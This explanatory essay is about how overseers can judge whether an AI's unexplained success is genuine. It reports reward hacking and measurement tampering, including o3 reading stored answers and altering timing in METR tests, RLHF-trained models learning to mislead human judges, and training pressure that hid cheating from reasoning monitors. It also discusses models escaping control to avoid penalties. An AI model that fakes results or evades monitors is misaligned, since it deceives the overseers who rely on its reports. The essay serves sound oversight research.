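# Unexplained but Apparently Successful AI Actions: How to Judge Whether They Succeed for the Intended Reasons

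## The problem of a success nobody can explain

In reinforcement learning, an AI model acts and receives a score, called the *reward*, and training adjusts the model to score higher next time. For many tasks nobody can write a formula for the reward, so a person has to judge the results, sometimes with help from other AI models. The *overseer* is whoever supplies this judgement or approves the model's actions. Overseers can rarely observe what matters directly, so they rely on measurements such as camera images, test results or account balances. An *apparent success* is an outcome that looks good on every measurement available to the overseer. It is unexplained if the overseer cannot follow the actions that produced it. In that case, the model may have found a better solution than any person would have, or it may have produced good measurements without achieving the intended result.

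### The hand in front of the ball

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots using human feedback instead of a written goal. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) shows one robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead moved its hand between the camera and a yellow ball. The people judging the footage rewarded it because it seemed to be holding the ball.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set out the training method in full. A person watches two clips of the robot, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A separate network learns to predict these choices by giving each clip a score. If the two clips score R₁ and R₂, the network predicts that the person will prefer clip 1 with probability

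exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)),

so equal scores mean a coin toss, and a lead of two points means about 88 per cent. Training fits the scores to the choices people actually made. Meanwhile the robot trains to collect as much predicted score as it can.

The robot's reward depends on the person's choice, and that choice depends on a picture, so nothing in this loop checks whether the robot is holding the ball. The scoring network takes the robot's own observations and actions as input, not the picture, so it may well have had the data to distinguish a real grip from an apparent one. But the labels did not train it to use that data, because a person who saw a hand over a ball gave the same verdict whether or not the robot had gripped it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 stories about surprising AI behaviour, identifies the single viewpoint as the cause and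 adds that the robot earned its reward without the fine motor skills that handling objects requires.

OpenAI's researchers fixed the problem by drawing thick white lines into the scene, which made depth easy to judge. In *Heuristic Arguments* (2023), Eric Neyman, an AI alignment theorist at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), suggests adding a second camera at another angle. Either repair works because somebody had noticed the trick, which is easy to see through once a person knows about it.

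The method depends on tasks where a good result is easy to recognise even if it is hard to specify. In the main demonstration, a simulated figure learned to do a backflip from about 900 human choices, which took less than an hour of one person's time. The researchers spent two hours writing a reward formula by hand, and it produced a clumsier flip.

Some tricks might be impossible for any person to see through, from any angle or with any lines drawn in. Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper and now ARC's executive director, discusses this possibility in *Returning to ARC*. He writes that even people who are optimistic about monitoring AI systems mostly expect it to fail at some point, when humans can no longer recognise malicious behaviour after someone has pointed it out. He has no idea when that will happen, but he guesses there is a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing methods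 of alignment and control break down before AI is broadly superhuman.

### The SmartVault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, invented a scenario to make this prospect precise. The SmartVault is a building that guards a diamond. It is full of sensors and actuators, which in combination can stop very sophisticated burglars, and its owner has no idea how to operate them. The owner can only watch the room through a camera. So an AI runs the building, in this way:

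1. A *predictor* takes the camera footage so far, o, and a possible sequence of actions, a. It forecasts what the camera will show if the SmartVault carries out that sequence. Call the forecast P(o, a).
2. People look at forecasts and rate them. A footage of a diamond on its pedestal rates well, an empty pedestal badly. A second model, H, learns to reproduce their ratings.
3. A search goes through many possible sequences, and the SmartVault carries out the one whose forecast H rates highest.

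In one line, the SmartVault picks the a that maximises H(P(o, a)).

The action sequence appears in that expression only once, inside the predictor, and H receives only the forecast footage. Suppose two sequences lead to the same footage, one by shutting a door and the other by firing four hundred actuators in an order that no engineer can make sense of. H gives both exactly the same rating. If the second sequence's footage looked even slightly better, that sequence would be chosen.

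There are also far more strange sequences than plain ones. A vault with just ten on-off switches has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 settings at each moment, so over twenty moments it has 2²⁰⁰ possible sequences, or roughly 10⁶⁰. A person could follow only a tiny fraction of them. That fraction may be enough against a clumsy burglar, since locking the door gives a perfect picture. But a cleverer burglar defeats the locked door, and then any sequence that still produces a good picture is among those a person couldn't follow. A search that finds such a sequence is working properly, because the owner asked for good results and it looked for them everywhere it could.

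The expression also doesn't depend on what happens to the diamond. Some action sequences keep it on its pedestal, while others let the burglar take it and leave a fake, or feed the camera an old picture. If the predicted pictures are the same, the sequences get the same rating. Making the measurements look good without doing the task is called *measurement tampering*, and the SmartVault can do it without any intent to deceive, because its search ranks pictures. Christiano, Xu and Cotra see one asymmetry: to predict the picture correctly, the predictor must somehow have computed what happens to the camera. They would therefore like to add a reporter, a part trained to answer questions about what the model knows.

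*MONA* (2025) proposes a way to change the training procedure so that it favours plans people can follow. At each step, the agent receives its immediate reward plus an approval term, which is the overseer's estimate of how much that step improved future prospects. Later outcomes do not affect the reward for earlier steps. An opaque strategy therefore earns no extra reward, so the agent has no incentive to learn one. In the vault example, the overseer would rate the actions as well as the footage.

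That is probably the right answer for many tasks. But it limits the system to plans whose value the overseer can foresee, so the overseer won't approve a brilliant move that looks pointless. Christiano and colleagues doubt that everyone will accept this limit. They argue that if choosing incomprehensible plans by their predicted results turns out to work very well, somebody will have a strong incentive to build systems that do it.

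### The exact question

Neyman's talk reduces the problem to a model, a set of past cases, and one new case. His doctoral thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), gives a fuller version, which follows in slightly adapted notation.

Let M be a model, and let R(x, M(x)) be the reward it receives for its action on an input x. Let D be a *trusted set* of past cases in which the overseer is confident that M did what was wanted. The average reward over D is high. Now suppose M receives a *novel input* x* outside D, and R(x*, M(x*)) is also high, but the overseer cannot fully follow what M does. The problem is to determine whether M received a high reward on x* for the same reasons as on D.

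For the SmartVault, D might consist of nights on which the building did something simple, such as locking a door, and somebody went in and examined the diamond the next morning. On those nights the camera showed a diamond for the *intended reason*, which is that the diamond was there. x* is a night when a better-equipped burglar breaks in. The SmartVault runs through its four hundred actuators, and in the morning the camera shows a diamond.

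The formulation requires that M's past successes on D were real. High reward on D is not enough to show this, because the reward would also be high if M had been fooling the camera from the start, and in that case "the same reasons as before" would mean fooling it again. Someone has to verify the past successes by other means, which is feasible for easy cases but gets harder as the cases in D come to resemble x*.

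Comparing rewards cannot answer the question, because the reward is high both on D and on x*. Observing M's behavior from the outside generally cannot answer it either. Neyman gives the example of an AI financial assistant that trades stocks, moves money between accounts and pays taxes. R checks its actions for legal compliance and then rewards profit. The assistant can earn this reward by trading well, or by laundering money and hiding it well enough to pass the compliance check. Suppose it traded well on every case in D, and on x* it again made a profit and passed the check.

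An overseer can check more thoroughly, say by hiring a forensic accountant, and this may well catch the laundering. But the accountant's verdict then becomes part of the reward, so the overseer faces the same problem with the cases that pass the accountant too. Better checks leave fewer ways to cheat, but they do not by themselves show whether the remaining successes are honest, because a sufficiently capable deceiver would produce whatever outward behaviour passes the checks. Neyman therefore hopes to detect deception by looking inside the model, whose internal processes probably differ between doing the task and working out how to deceive the overseer.

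The phrase "the same reasons" is much less clear than the rest of the statement. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* illustrates the idea with a theft that takes place between two frames of video. A robber lifts the diamond and puts down a fake that reflects light in almost exactly the same way, so the image never changes. On an ordinary night the image stays the same because light keeps bouncing off one stable arrangement of atoms, but on the night of the theft it does so because the robber studied the diamond and built an object to match. The ordinary explanation therefore no longer accounts for the image.

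In this example, a different reason means that the diamond is missing, but this need not be the case. The SmartVault might have kept the diamond safe by a method that never occurred in D. The correct answer to Neyman's question would then be "no, for different reasons", even though the diamond was still in place.

### Understood and successful are different things

When people see an unexplained success, they tend to confuse the question of whether anyone can follow what the model did with the question of whether it completed the task. All four combinations of yes and no answers occur.

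| | The task succeeded | The task failed |
|---|---|---|
| **People could follow the behaviour** | The simulated backflip | The boat that circled a lagoon |
| **People could not follow it at the time** | AlphaGo's Move 37 | The photograph hidden in a map |

Anyone who watches the clip of the backflip can see what the figure is doing and that it lands. The boat comes from CoastRunners, a racing game in which OpenAI trained a model to maximise the score. As Dharna and colleagues retell it, the model found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and went round in circles knocking them over. The boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, but the model still scored about 20 per cent more than human players on average. Its strategy is easy to explain. The model appeared to succeed if judged by the score alone, but not to an overseer who also watched the footage.

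In a 2016 game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played a move so unconventional, Move 37, that Go players wondered whether the operator had made a mistake. The move helped AlphaGo win the game.

Of the four cases, the photograph hidden in the map is the least familiar and the closest to the SmartVault. CycleGAN learns to translate one kind of image into another, here aerial photographs into street maps. In training, the maps must look like real maps, and the system must turn each one back into the original photograph. A map leaves out most of what a photograph contains, so this reconstruction should be hard, but CycleGAN did it suspiciously well. In one photograph, a white roof had a pattern of black dots. The map showed the area as plain grey, yet the dots reappeared in their places in the reconstructed photograph. Chu and colleagues found in 2017 that the system was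 hiding a copy of the photograph in the map as a faint high-frequency pattern that people cannot see. The system met both training requirements without learning the translation its designers wanted.

That case sits in the bottom row only because of the words "at the time". Once Chu and colleagues had found the hidden signal, people could follow it. The same is true of every published failure of this type, because an unexplained failure that nobody ever detects is recorded as a success. The published cases are therefore a poor guide to how common such failures are.

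Confusing whether an action can be understood with whether it succeeded leads to two kinds of mistake. An overseer who assumes an action failed because they can't follow it would reject Move 37. An overseer who accepts a result because its method makes sense would also accept the boat's result, since they have checked only the method. Understanding is still useful because it is often the quickest way to find out whether a task got done, but it is only one of several sources of evidence. In Go, for example, the final position determines who won even if nobody understood the moves.

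### Why this matters for scalable oversight

*Scalable oversight* refers to methods of supervising AI models on tasks that people cannot judge unaided, though the term's meaning has shifted somewhat. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) used it for cases where a designer knows the right objective, or at least has a way to evaluate it, but evaluating it is too burdensome to do often. For example, an office-cleaning robot should throw away a stray sweet wrapper but keep a stray phone. It could ask people whether they had lost anything, but not about every object on the floor. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) addressed a harder problem, supervising "systems that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task".

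The phone's owner can settle the matter, but there may be nobody to ask about a system that outperforms everyone. The SmartVault involves both difficulties. Sending someone in to examine the diamond is expensive but possible, whereas nobody can understand the four hundred actuator commands at any price.

Bowman and colleagues also ran an experiment that relied on questions with known answers, as research on this problem usually does. Small groups of non-experts answered hard multiple-choice questions and could consult an unreliable AI assistant through chat. The assisted groups scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. This is encouraging evidence that people can get good answers out of a model they have no reason to trust. The researchers could measure the improvement because they had an answer key. An overseer judging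 an unexplained success doesn't have one, so even an overseer who does equally well has no comparable way to find out.

Every verdict on an unexplained success goes back into the model through training, so the training signal is only as good as the overseer's judgement. OpenAI said in 2017 that its own method was "only as good as the human evaluator's intuition about what behaviors look correct". If overseers approve a faked success, training makes faking more common, and if they mark down whatever they can't understand, it removes real improvements along with the fakes. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), doing well on the training task must reliably indicate doing well on the real task, and this must remain true when the model moves from training to deployment (in Neyman's terms, from D to x*).

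Nobody has yet shown that the link holds when the model is much stronger than its overseer. One leading proposal is debate, in which AI models argue over an answer in front of a weaker judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier work that compared debate with other oversight protocols in four games. Debate did best at a fixed gap in strength, but every protocol's success rate fell as the overseen system grew stronger. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.

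Neyman says the belief that better oversight will be enough is fairly common, and he has some sympathy for it. But he thinks this is far from guaranteed, since an advanced model could learn to exploit the remaining loopholes. A developer who discovers a faked success can penalise it and train the model again, but *Returning to ARC* warns that this may produce a model that still seeks reward and tries harder to avoid the penalty. The model could avoid it by no longer faking successes or by faking them in ways the developer does not find, and the developer's measurements would look the same in either case.

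## How likely an apparent success is to be false

Before examining an individual action, an overseer can ask how often apparent successes at that kind of task are false. This *base rate* determines how reliable later checks need to be. Suppose a check catches nineteen out of twenty false successes. If only one apparent success in a thousand is false, the check is more than reliable enough. If there are a hundred false successes for every real one, five false ones will pass the check, and most of the successes that pass will still be false.

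### Counting the plans

Take every plan the SmartVault could try on a given night. Some plans keep the diamond on its pedestal, and the camera shows it there. Call their share g. Others lose the diamond, and the camera shows it anyway. Call their share t, for tampering. All the rest give a bad picture. Now draw a plan at random and keep it only if the picture looks good. The chance of keeping it is g + t, and the chance of keeping a false one is t, so

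P(false given looks good) = t / (g + t).

Suppose one plan in 100,000 fools the camera. Against a clumsy burglar, one plan in 100 protects the diamond, because almost any plan that shuts the door works. Against a much better burglar, only one plan in 10 million protects it.

| | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| **Real successes in 10 million plans** | 100,000 | 1 |
| **False successes in 10 million plans** | 100 | 100 |
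| **Share of apparent successes that are false** | about 0.1% | about 99% |
| **Average number of draws before one looks good** | about 100 | about 99,000 |

The camera is equally easy to fool on both nights, but the hard task has almost no real solutions left, so most of the plans that look good are fakes. An overseer can't see this in the morning picture, but can infer it from the length of the search. If the SmartVault rejected 99,000 plans before finding one that looked good, real solutions must be very rare.

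The share of apparent successes that are false depends only on how common fakes are relative to real solutions. If the two are equally common, half of all apparent successes are false. Overseers will seldom know how common either is, but they can often judge whether a result would be easier to fake than to achieve, and roughly by how much.

### A trained model does not draw at random

The formula assumes that plans come up at random and that appearance alone decides which one to keep. The SmartVault's search comes fairly close to this, but it takes the best-looking plan instead of any plan that looks good, which favours fakes if they look better than real successes. For example, an old picture of the diamond may well look cleaner than live footage of a room during a break-in.

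A trained model is further from a random draw. Suppose it produces real solutions a times as often as chance would, and fakes b times as often. The odds that an apparent success is false are then

(t / g) × (b / a).

On the hard task, random drawing gives odds of 100 to 1 that a success is false. If a model is 10,000 times as likely as random drawing to find a real solution but only 10 times as likely to find a fake, the odds drop to 1 to 10, and about 9 per cent of its successes are false. On the easy task, random drawing gives odds of 1 to 1,000. If a model is 10,000 times as likely to find a fake but only 10 times as likely to find a real solution, the odds become even, and half its successes are false. The chance that a success is false therefore depends on the model's training as well as the difficulty of the task.

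With AlphaGo, a grew while b had almost no room to grow, because the reward was the result of the game. Most tasks offer more room for *reward hacking*, which means earning a high reward without doing what the designers intended. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains why b tends to grow. When a real success and a fake earn the same score, as they do in the SmartVault, optimisation moves towards whichever is easier to produce. A more capable model doesn't automatically escape this, because the same optimisation process produces both breakthroughs and exploits, as Dharna and colleagues point out.

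### How a mistaken reward becomes a habit

Wang and colleagues describe a common form of training that maximises a model's reward minus a penalty for moving away from its starting behaviour. The ideal solution multiplies each plan's starting probability by exp(r/β), where r is the plan's reward and β sets the strength of the penalty, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. A real success and a fake one with the same reward get the same multiplier, so the ratio of their probabilities doesn't change, while visible failures almost disappear.

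On the hard task, the overseer would see the model go from almost never producing a picture that looks good to producing one nearly every time, but 99 per cent of those pictures would be false. The share could be even higher in actual training, which can only reinforce what the model tries. In a million random attempts at the hard task, a model would find about ten fakes and have roughly a one in ten chance of finding any real solution.

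Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether something like this happens to human judges when models are trained on human feedback in the ordinary way. They used two language models of about 7 billion parameters, small by today's standards. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and judges had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. The other wrote programs, and judges had ten minutes to assess each program and could run it on their own tests.

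The researchers trained the question-answering model twice, once with a reward learned from people's judgements of similar answers and once with a reward learned from general preferences between chatbot replies. For programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, which they chose to imitate how the judges worked. They knew the correct answers, so they could check the judges' verdicts before and after training.

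| | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Questions, reward from similar judgements** | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| **Questions, reward from general preferences** | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| **Programs** | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In all three cases, judges approved more of the output after training, though its correctness barely improved. In the formula, t rose while g stayed about the same. The last two columns give the percentage of wrong outputs that judges accepted, but an overseer wants to know the percentage of accepted outputs that are wrong. If half of all answers are right and judges accept every right one, the first row means that 29 per cent of accepted answers were false before training and 39 per cent after it.

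The question-answering model had learned to invent more convincing evidence and to argue for wrong answers without contradicting itself. The programs became harder to read, so judges relied more on running tests. Wrong programs often passed all the tests a judge wrote, even though those tests had played no part in training. The judges of the programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's output than on the original's, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the model got better at the task and misled people much less often when it was wrong, which points to the flawed reward as the cause. Judges with hours instead of minutes might have done better, but a developer collecting many thousands of judgements usually can't spend hours on each one.

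A model that learns to cheat on some tasks can also cheat on others. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that after models were trained on examples of cheating that did only minor harm, their rate of successful cheating on tasks where it would do serious harm rose from 28 to 78 per cent. The tasks were all synthetic and had a similar structure, which probably made it easier for the cheating to carry over.

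### Penalising the cheating that somebody notices

The obvious remedy is to look for fakes and penalise them. The hard task described earlier has a hundred fakes for every real success. If a monitor recognises ninety of those fakes, training drives the ninety towards zero, and the ten it misses and the real success make up a larger share of the apparent successes.

| What the model does on the hard task | Before the penalty | After the penalty |
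|---|---|---|
| **Succeeds for real** | 1% | 9% |
| **Fakes success and escapes the monitor** | 10% | 91% |
| **Fakes success and gets caught** | 89% | almost 0% |

The penalty did some good, because real success is nine times as common as before, but undetected cheating has increased just as much. The developer sees detected cheating fall from 89 per cent to almost nothing, and would be badly mistaken to conclude that the model had become honest.

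Christiano warned in 2026 that models may try harder to avoid penalties, and he says the last few years of evidence have only made this look more likely. A powerful enough model might eventually escape human control to cheat without being penalised. Its developer would try to detect the problem, regain control and retrain it, so the model would have a reason to prevent each of those steps too. Christiano presents this as a risk, and writes that it isn't clear whether scaling up current training would lead models to seek reward robustly.

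METR, a non-profit that evaluates new AI models, gives a similar warning in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). It expects that penalising whatever a monitor catches would discourage some cheating but also teach models to cheat subtly. It suggests using the monitor to find flaws in the scoring, then fixing them, instead of punishing the model.

A serious objection is that the table treats each plan as a separate entry, but neural networks don't learn that way. One adjustment to a network changes its behaviour in many situations, so penalising ninety kinds of fake may make it less likely to produce the other ten. A commenter on *The era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment* argues that if a model can learn that reaching the right answer in mathematics is good, it can learn in the same way that flagrant lying and cheating are bad. METR also acknowledges that more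 training to follow people's instructions, in more varied settings, might be enough to stop models exploiting automatic scoring.

The disagreement is over whether the penalties teach a network "don't fake results" or "don't get caught". If the monitor catches every fake during training, the two lessons fit the rewards equally well, and honesty may be simpler to learn. But every fake the monitor misses earns a reward, which is evidence for "don't get caught". The reply is therefore strongest for cheating that people can reliably recognise, which is what "flagrant" means, and weakest for tasks where nobody can follow what the model did.

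*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on one of its models, looks back at a small training run, separate from any production model, in which training put pressure on the model's written reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with cheating became 61 per cent less frequent over the run, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of cheating that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run without that pressure, the model kept mentioning its cheating about as often as before.

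In this case, the penalty hid the evidence of cheating without stopping the cheating. This doesn't settle the argument, because the penalty applied to what the model wrote, and a penalty on the cheating itself might generalise better. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to study such questions by measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common.

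### Cheating rates in recent models

In 2025, METR looked for cheating by o3, an OpenAI model, on two collections of tasks. o3 cheated in 0.7 per cent of runs on HCAST, a broad set that includes many software tasks, and in about 30 per cent of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research and engineering tasks. On one RE-Bench task it cheated in every run. In another case, METR asked o3 for a fast program, and o3 wrote one that found the correct answer already stored in the scoring system and returned it. It also interfered with the timing, so the measurements showed a correct result in almost no time.

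METR offers three possible reasons for the gap between the two collections: on RE-Bench, the model could read the whole scoring function, the tasks may have been harder, and the software around the model was different. Ignorance of what people wanted is a poor explanation for the cheating. After o3 planned the trick with the stored answer, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it said no every time. People who attempted METR's tasks had a financial incentive to score well, yet METR knows of only one who cheated in a comparable way.

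These rates are the share of all runs in which a model cheated, but an overseer needs to know the share of apparent successes that are false. If a model cheats successfully in 1 per cent of runs and solves the task honestly in 2 per cent, a third of its apparent successes are false. METR also concluded that its counts might be considerable underestimates, because when it tried two ways of finding cheats in an older model's runs, each missed cases that the other caught.

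More recent measurements also link cheating to difficulty. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave nine models 20 programming tasks from three large open-source projects, with three attempts per task. He removed the solutions from the test environment and cut off the network, so he measured how often models looked for an answer they couldn't reach. Nearly all of them did this on hard tasks, usually after an honest attempt had stalled, but rarely on easy ones. Gui attributes the habit to training environments where the answer was available.

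The models differed a great deal. On the ten tasks from two of the projects, MiniMax M3.1 Flash went looking on nine, while Kimi K2.7 did nothing suspicious beyond one check that Gui regards as ordinary engineering. Claude Opus 4.8, Gui's baseline, did nothing suspicious on any of the 20 tasks apart from that same check. The study didn't include OpenAI's models. Gui picked the tasks to provoke cheating, so the study's rates are weak evidence about everyday use. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) found that coding models still did worse on hidden tests than on visible ones, and that the gap was wider for smaller models.

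In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt describes a problem that is harder to define than cheating on a test. Drawing mainly on his own use of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, he reports that on large or hard-to-check tasks, the models skipped difficult parts, claimed to have finished and played down the problems. He calls this *apparent-success-seeking*. He doubts that it reflects deliberate sabotage and suspects that it comes from training on hard-to-grade tasks, where work that looked complete earned the reward.

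Greenblatt observed that runs in which the model cheated and overstated its work achieved less but looked better. An overseer who starts several runs and keeps the most impressive one is therefore selecting for false successes. Greenblatt reports impressions rather than counts, and he uses the models on unusually difficult work, so his experience is probably worse than most people's. But unexplained successes are also most likely to turn up in difficult work that is hard to check.

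Newer models seem to cheat less. Greenblatt found Opus 4.6 better than 4.5 at finishing what it had started, and Gui reads Opus 4.8's clean record as a sign that earlier problems with Claude models have gone. In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Greenblatt estimated a chance of about 70 per cent that the behaviour he saw would be greatly reduced within a year. But he thought it very likely that similar behaviour would persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking the work is not much easier than doing it.

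The improvement is good news for tasks that resemble the tests, but it's weaker evidence about actions that nobody can follow, because these measurements all depend on somebody recognising the cheating. METR wrote in 2025 that if blatant cheating stopped appearing, it would need to look more carefully to make sure the problem had gone.

### What should move the estimate

An overseer should raise the estimate if:

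- the task is at or beyond the limit of what the model can do, or the model found its solution only after a very long search;
- the model could see how the scoring worked;
- the result is much better than anyone expected, which is how METR found many of its cases;
- the overseer kept the best-looking of many attempts;
- training rewarded quick human judgements of the same kind that the overseer is now relying on;
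- the developer trained the model against the monitor that now reports no cheating.

An overseer should lower it if:

- real solutions are known to be common, or faking the result would take more skill than achieving it;
- the same model seldom cheated on equally hard tasks whose results people could verify, and the developer did not train it on those tests;
- the model had an instruction suited to the situation. General requests not to cheat had almost no effect on o3 in METR's tests, but in *Reproducing METR's RE-bench reward hacking results*, a small replication, one more situational instruction cut its cheating from ten runs out of ten to three.

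## Results that can be checked without being understood

Anyone can check a completed sudoku by confirming that each row, column and box contains every digit once, regardless of how the solver found the answer. No fake can pass this check, so t is zero in the formula t / (g + t), and the share of apparent successes that are false is also zero.

If no fake can pass a check, any solution that passes is real, however rare real solutions are. With such a check, the SmartVault's search on the hard task would try about 10 million plans on average instead of 99,000, but the plan it accepted would be a real one. The longer search would take more computation, but it would not be a bad sign, as it was when only the camera judged the plans.

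After estimating how often such successes are false, an overseer should therefore ask whether the result can be checked without being understood. Few results outside puzzles can be checked perfectly this way. Games with fixed rules, proofs that a computer verifies and designs that a laboratory can test come closest.

### AlphaGo's Move 37

In the second game of the 2016 match in Seoul, AlphaGo's 37th move was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opposing stone to press it towards the edge of the board. Go players learn early to play this move on the third or fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo played it on the fifth, which is conventionally thought to give the opponent too much territory along the edge, so players suspected that the operator had made a mistake.

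Dharna and colleagues collected an account from Marc Lanctot, who helped build AlphaGo and watched the game with other DeepMind staff in London. Lucas Baker, who knew both Go and the technology behind AlphaGo, was explaining the moves to the room and paused when this one appeared. It was not a move he would have expected in a human game. The group spent the next hour or two debating what AlphaGo's plan might be.

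People who had helped build AlphaGo could not explain what it had done. But the rules of Go determine the winner without an explanation, and AlphaGo won when Lee Sedol resigned.

A win doesn't prove that every move was good, though, because a strong player can make a poor move and still win. The evidence for Move 37 itself built up more slowly. David Silver, another of AlphaGo's developers, says that players now consider the move reasonable, and Lanctot points to 2023 research which found that people have played better Go since they began learning from such programs.

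A single result is even weaker evidence when luck affects it. Libratus, a poker program that beat top professionals in 2017, sometimes bet around $10,000 when the pot held about $100. Good players had avoided such bets because they associated them with bad players. Any one of these bets could have paid off by chance, so the winning margin over the whole competition was needed to show that the strategy worked.

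### What a record of wins leaves open

In work that began in 2022, Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports that this program, which human amateurs could beat, won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength.

The attacking program's main strategy was to let KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then surround the ring from outside. KataGo played as if the ring were safe until it was too late to save it. People could learn the strategy too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, used it to win 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play.

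An earlier attack by the same team got KataGo to pass too soon. The games were then scored under rules written for computers, which count stones that human players would normally agree to remove as dead. Some Go players objected that KataGo had really won those games. So even in Go, people can disagree about whether the formal rules match what they mean by winning.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), including repeated training against the attacks. Some stopped known attacks, but none stopped newly trained attackers. Most of the successful attacks were new versions of the ring.

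In Neyman's notation, KataGo's games against ordinary opponents are the trusted set D, and a game with the ring is the novel input x*. KataGo's wins on D were real and could be verified, but they didn't predict what would happen on x*. Its losses could also be verified using the rules of Go, but only once each game was over. That is acceptable in Go, where losing a game does little harm, but the owner of a diamond would want to know about a failure earlier.

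### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero had learned

Once a program has produced very good results, people can try to understand it. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned chess by playing against itself. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched its network for chess ideas that people did not have. They defined a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity that separates the line of play AlphaZero chose from weaker lines it had considered. They kept a concept only if a weaker version of the network could learn it from examples and it was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games.

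Four grandmasters then tried puzzles that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles. All four improved, by 6 to 42 percentage points.

Four players are a small sample, and some of the gain may have come from practice with unusual puzzles. The test also counted AlphaZero's preferred move as the correct answer, so it measured how well the grandmasters had learned to predict AlphaZero. The reason to think those moves were worth learning was still AlphaZero's record in games. The study is encouraging, though, because it suggests that people can learn ideas from some unexplained successes.

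### A proof that a computer verifies

Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check every step. The checker accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms or from earlier steps by fixed rules of logic. It applies the same rules whether the proof was written by a person or an AI model, even if the proof is far too long or strange for anyone to follow. Unless the checker has a bug, a model that searches millions of odd-looking candidate proofs for one that Lean accepts will find either a valid proof or nothing. Reporting on an OpenAI proof about the equations of fluid flow, Scientific American wrote that certification in Lean "all but guarantees its correctness".

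In October 2026, models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi had proposed in 1999. ETH concerns 3-SAT, a problem that can be described with n on-off switches and a list of conditions. Each condition lists three switches with a position for each, and is met if at least one of them is in its listed position. The problem is to find out whether some setting of the switches meets every condition. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ attempts. Cleverer methods reduce the exponent, but under ETH every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some constant c greater than zero.

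Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, gives the new running time in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. Leaving aside a factor that hardly matters, OpenAI's algorithm takes

2^O(n · log log n / √(log n))

steps, where the O allows for a constant multiplier. Divide the exponent by n, and what remains is log log n / √(log n), which shrinks towards zero as n grows. It therefore falls below any constant c that ETH could name, and the hypothesis is false.

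Fortnow added that he had not verified the proof, but that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was "toast". By Anthropic's count, more than 800 papers assume ETH or a stronger hypothesis, usually to argue that some other problem is hard. Those problems may still be hard, as Fortnow points out, but the papers no longer give a reason to think so.

People took longer to understand the proof. OpenAI's first version was "completely unreadable", and a team spent ten days rewriting it, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). The computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon posted simpler proofs that gave up some speed, and Fortnow recommended starting with O'Donnell's. A month after the announcements, Cook (2026) reported in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that a simpler refutation was available.

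People could check a proof without understanding it long before AI. Fortnow recalls in *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that as a new graduate student in 1985, he spent many hours on a handwritten manuscript until he felt he had checked every step. When his adviser asked for the intuition behind the proof instead of the details, he had none to offer.

### Whether the theorem is the one people meant

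Lean can check that a proof establishes the theorem stated in the file, but not that this is the theorem people intended.

Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, states that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Suppose somebody enters it in Lean, forgets to exclude zero, and asks a model to prove or refute the statement. The model can refute it in one line, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. Lean would correctly accept this refutation, even though it has no bearing on Fermat's theorem. The mistake makes t greater than zero again, and because the fake is much easier to find than a real proof, a search would probably find it first.

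Most people would spot a missing condition in such a famous theorem. A formal version of ETH is harder to read, because it must also define what an algorithm is and how to count its steps.

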